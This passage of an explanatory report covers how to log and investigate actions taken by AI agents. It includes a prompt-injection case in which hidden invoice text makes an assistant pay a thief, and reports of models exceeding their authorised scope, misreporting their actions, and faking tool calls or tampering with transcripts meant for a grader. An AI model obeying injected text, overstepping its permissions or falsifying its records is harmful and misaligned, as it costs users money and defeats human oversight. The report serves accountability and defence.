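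Companies now have another reason to work on this problem. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

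### What the log should contain

Since assistants can misdescribe what they did, the software around the model should write the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends a record that connects the user's request with the permissions, the action, the data it affected, the time and any checks. To show whose action it was, the log also needs the exact content the assistant read and the source of each detail it used. In case C, the entries might look like this:

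| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task reference | 2071 |
| Request | 9:02, from the owner's account: "Clear my inbox and pay what we owe" |
| Permissions | Pay suppliers up to $5,000 each, with no rule about new accounts |
| Software | Versions of the model and the product, and the settings in force |
| Content read | 9:04, invoice attached to an unopened email, with a full copy including the hidden text |
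| Change of plan | From paying the account on file to paying an account ending in 7745 |
| Source of each detail | Amount from the visible invoice, account number from the hidden text |
| Checks and approvals | None |
| Action and result | 9:05, transfer of $4,800, with the bank's reference number |
| Report to the user | 9:06, "Paid supplier, $4,800", opened at 17:40 |

These entries show that the owner asked for bills to be paid, that the account number came from text no person would have seen, and that nobody approved the number. They also show that the developer's product accepted a new account without checking it, and that the report gave the owner no reason to object. An investigator would still need to apply the law to decide who bears the loss.

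The log's entries would look the same in case B as in case A, so only something outside the log, such as a phone call to the supplier, can show that the email was false.

### Testing what triggered the action

A log shows that the assistant read the invoice and then paid the thief, but not that it paid because of the invoice. An investigator can test this by removing the suspected trigger, running the task again and checking whether the assistant still pays. A single rerun proves little because models don't always respond the same way, so the investigator has to compare how often the assistant pays with and without the trigger over many runs.

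Suppose the investigator recreates the inbox from case C with a simulated bank. In 100 runs with the original invoice, the assistant pays the thief's account 94 times. In 100 runs with the hidden text deleted, it does so 3 times. The difference is

P(payment with the text) − P(payment without it) = 0.94 − 0.03 = 0.91

With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is about 0.06, so the hidden text clearly made a large difference. If the text never made the payment less likely, about 97% of the payments in the first set (0.91 ÷ 0.94) happened because of the text.

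The investigator should delete only the hidden text and count only payments to the account named in that text. Deleting the whole invoice would also stop an honest payment, because there would be no bill to pay.

Several practical problems limit the test:

- **Cost.** If each run costs 50 cents, 200 runs cost $100. That is reasonable for a $4,800 payment but absurd for a $5 one.
- **Changing websites.** A shop may have changed its prices or taken down a page since the original task, so the investigator needs saved copies. They also need the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.
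- **Runs that diverge.** Later steps can differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted text.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on improving how agents manage information, describes a method that reduces the cost and the divergence. The tester keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes what the model can see at a single decision, and compares repeated samples of that decision. In case C, the decision would be the choice of account. But if the assistant had already copied the false account number into its notes, the investigator would have to remove that copy as well as the hidden text in the invoice.

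Joint causes are harder to detect. If two emails contain the same false bank details, deleting only one may hardly change how often the assistant makes the payment, because it still acts on the other. Deleting both stops the payment. An investigator who tested each email separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The differences aren't shares of responsibility either. Deleting "pay what we owe" from the user's request might also lower the rate by 0.91, and two causes can't each have 91% of the responsibility. In case A, deleting the supplier's email would stop payments to the new account just as reliably as deleting the hidden text does in case C. The test can therefore identify the content that triggered an action, but it can't show whether the action was the user's.

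### When accurate records don't connect

An assistant's log covers only part of a purchase, because the shop and the payment service keep their own records. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the payment service records a charge, and the agent provider records the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

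The problem arises partly because the user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier. That general permission still works at the checkout, and the shop can't see that today's task excludes buying. Luitel suggests giving each task a random reference number that every company involved would store. The provider would also sign a record of the user's limits, and the shop would check it before accepting the order.

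Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides some of this, mainly through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has approved. In the version Google announced in September 2025, an intent mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent will make later, and a cart mandate covers particular items at a particular price. The signature shows that someone with the user's signing key approved those exact terms and that nobody has altered them since.

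A mandate doesn't prove that the user understood the terms or that the agent had a good reason for the purchase. In case D, a mandate for "invoices from existing suppliers" would let the supplier's system reject the upgrade. A broader mandate for "purchases from existing suppliers" would cover the upgrade and give the supplier signed evidence to use against the user. In case B, a mandate would stop the payment only if it specified the supplier's account and someone checked it.

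Luitel notes that AP2 also leaves open who bears a loss, how long each company must keep its evidence and how anyone can retrieve it later. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would not expressly require records that connect across companies, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. NIST, the federal standards agency, is working on how agents can prove their authority, but it has proposed starting with agents that work inside a single organisation.

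### People who never hear about the action

Even perfectly connected records may be useless to someone who doesn't know that the assistant acted. If hidden text makes an assistant forward a colleague's medical note, the colleague won't know to ask for the log.

To see what the public can learn about such problems, *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical documentation and governance frameworks. A researcher coded how clearly each one described particular features of AI agents:

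| Feature | Documents that clearly showed it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| How agents use tools | 40 |
| Records of what agents do | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| Checks placed before consequential actions | 6 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 |
| Ways to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| Ways for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly explained how to challenge an action, and it was about AI in general, not agents. Another 28 described part of a challenge process, often without explaining who would review a complaint or what the reviewer could do about it.

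The study measured what documents disclose, so companies may have better procedures than it found. It also used a selected sample, and no second coder checked the results. Still, someone harmed by an agent usually has only public information, so it matters to them whether a company has published a way to complain.

The paper proposes giving affected people their own limited view of the log. It would show them the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and how to get the action corrected. A reference number would let them complain without seeing the user's prompt or the rest of the inbox.

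Developers would have to deliberately design assistants to notify people other than the user. Riedl and Desai summarise the usual standard of honesty for language models as giving accurate information without misleading the user. That standard doesn't require telling anyone else. Assistants could notify people who lose money or whose private information goes to a stranger, but they shouldn't notify everyone mentioned in an inbox. In case B, the supplier should hear that its $4,800 went to someone else, which would also warn it that a criminal is using its name.

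### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Developers must build these systems to record events throughout their working life. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some decisions about public benefits. An assistant that pays a firm's bills would not usually count as high-risk, and the Act's duties on users don't cover personal, non-professional activity. If the same firm used the assistant to rank job applicants, the logging duties would apply, and the log could help show whether hidden text in a CV had changed the ranking. For most systems, the Act describes what logs should make possible, such as identifying risks, but doesn't list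 the fields they must contain.

EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### Objections to keeping logs

A log that could settle any dispute would contain a copy of everything the assistant read, including medical notes, passwords and other people's letters. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that such records can expose workers and users to surveillance without making it easier to get mistakes corrected.

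Developers can reduce the risk by storing less. For an email that leads to no action, the log could contain only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. The fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine, but it can't restore a deleted email, so the software should keep full copies of content that leads to a payment, a contract or a message to an outsider.

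It should also delete those copies eventually, but not too soon. In the incident record Vogel cites, the median incident took 70 days to be discovered, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence in most cases. Six months seems a reasonable minimum for payments, or longer if someone has complained.

Another objection is that the company keeping the log may be the one the user wants to sue. It can choose which events to record and how to describe them. Tamper-evident storage can make later changes visible, for example by including a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, but it can't reveal an event the company never recorded. The user should receive a copy of important entries at the time, and an investigator should compare the log with the bank's records.

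The assistant must not be able to edit the log either. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Some agents expected a grader to read the transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them.

The most serious objection is that a company can use a log to blame the user. If the entry about the hidden text was available, the company may say the user should have read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that making a system observable can replace holding anyone accountable for it, because users are left to check what it did when it is too late to intervene.

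This justifies limiting what a log can prove against a user, but not doing without one. Without the log in case C, the owner would struggle to show that the account number came from hidden text. A fair rule would treat the user as knowing what the report clearly told them, but not what they could have found by searching the log. The company would then have a reason to put important facts in the report. If it sent only "Paid supplier, $4,800", it couldn't later use the log entry about the new account to argue that the user had accepted the payment.
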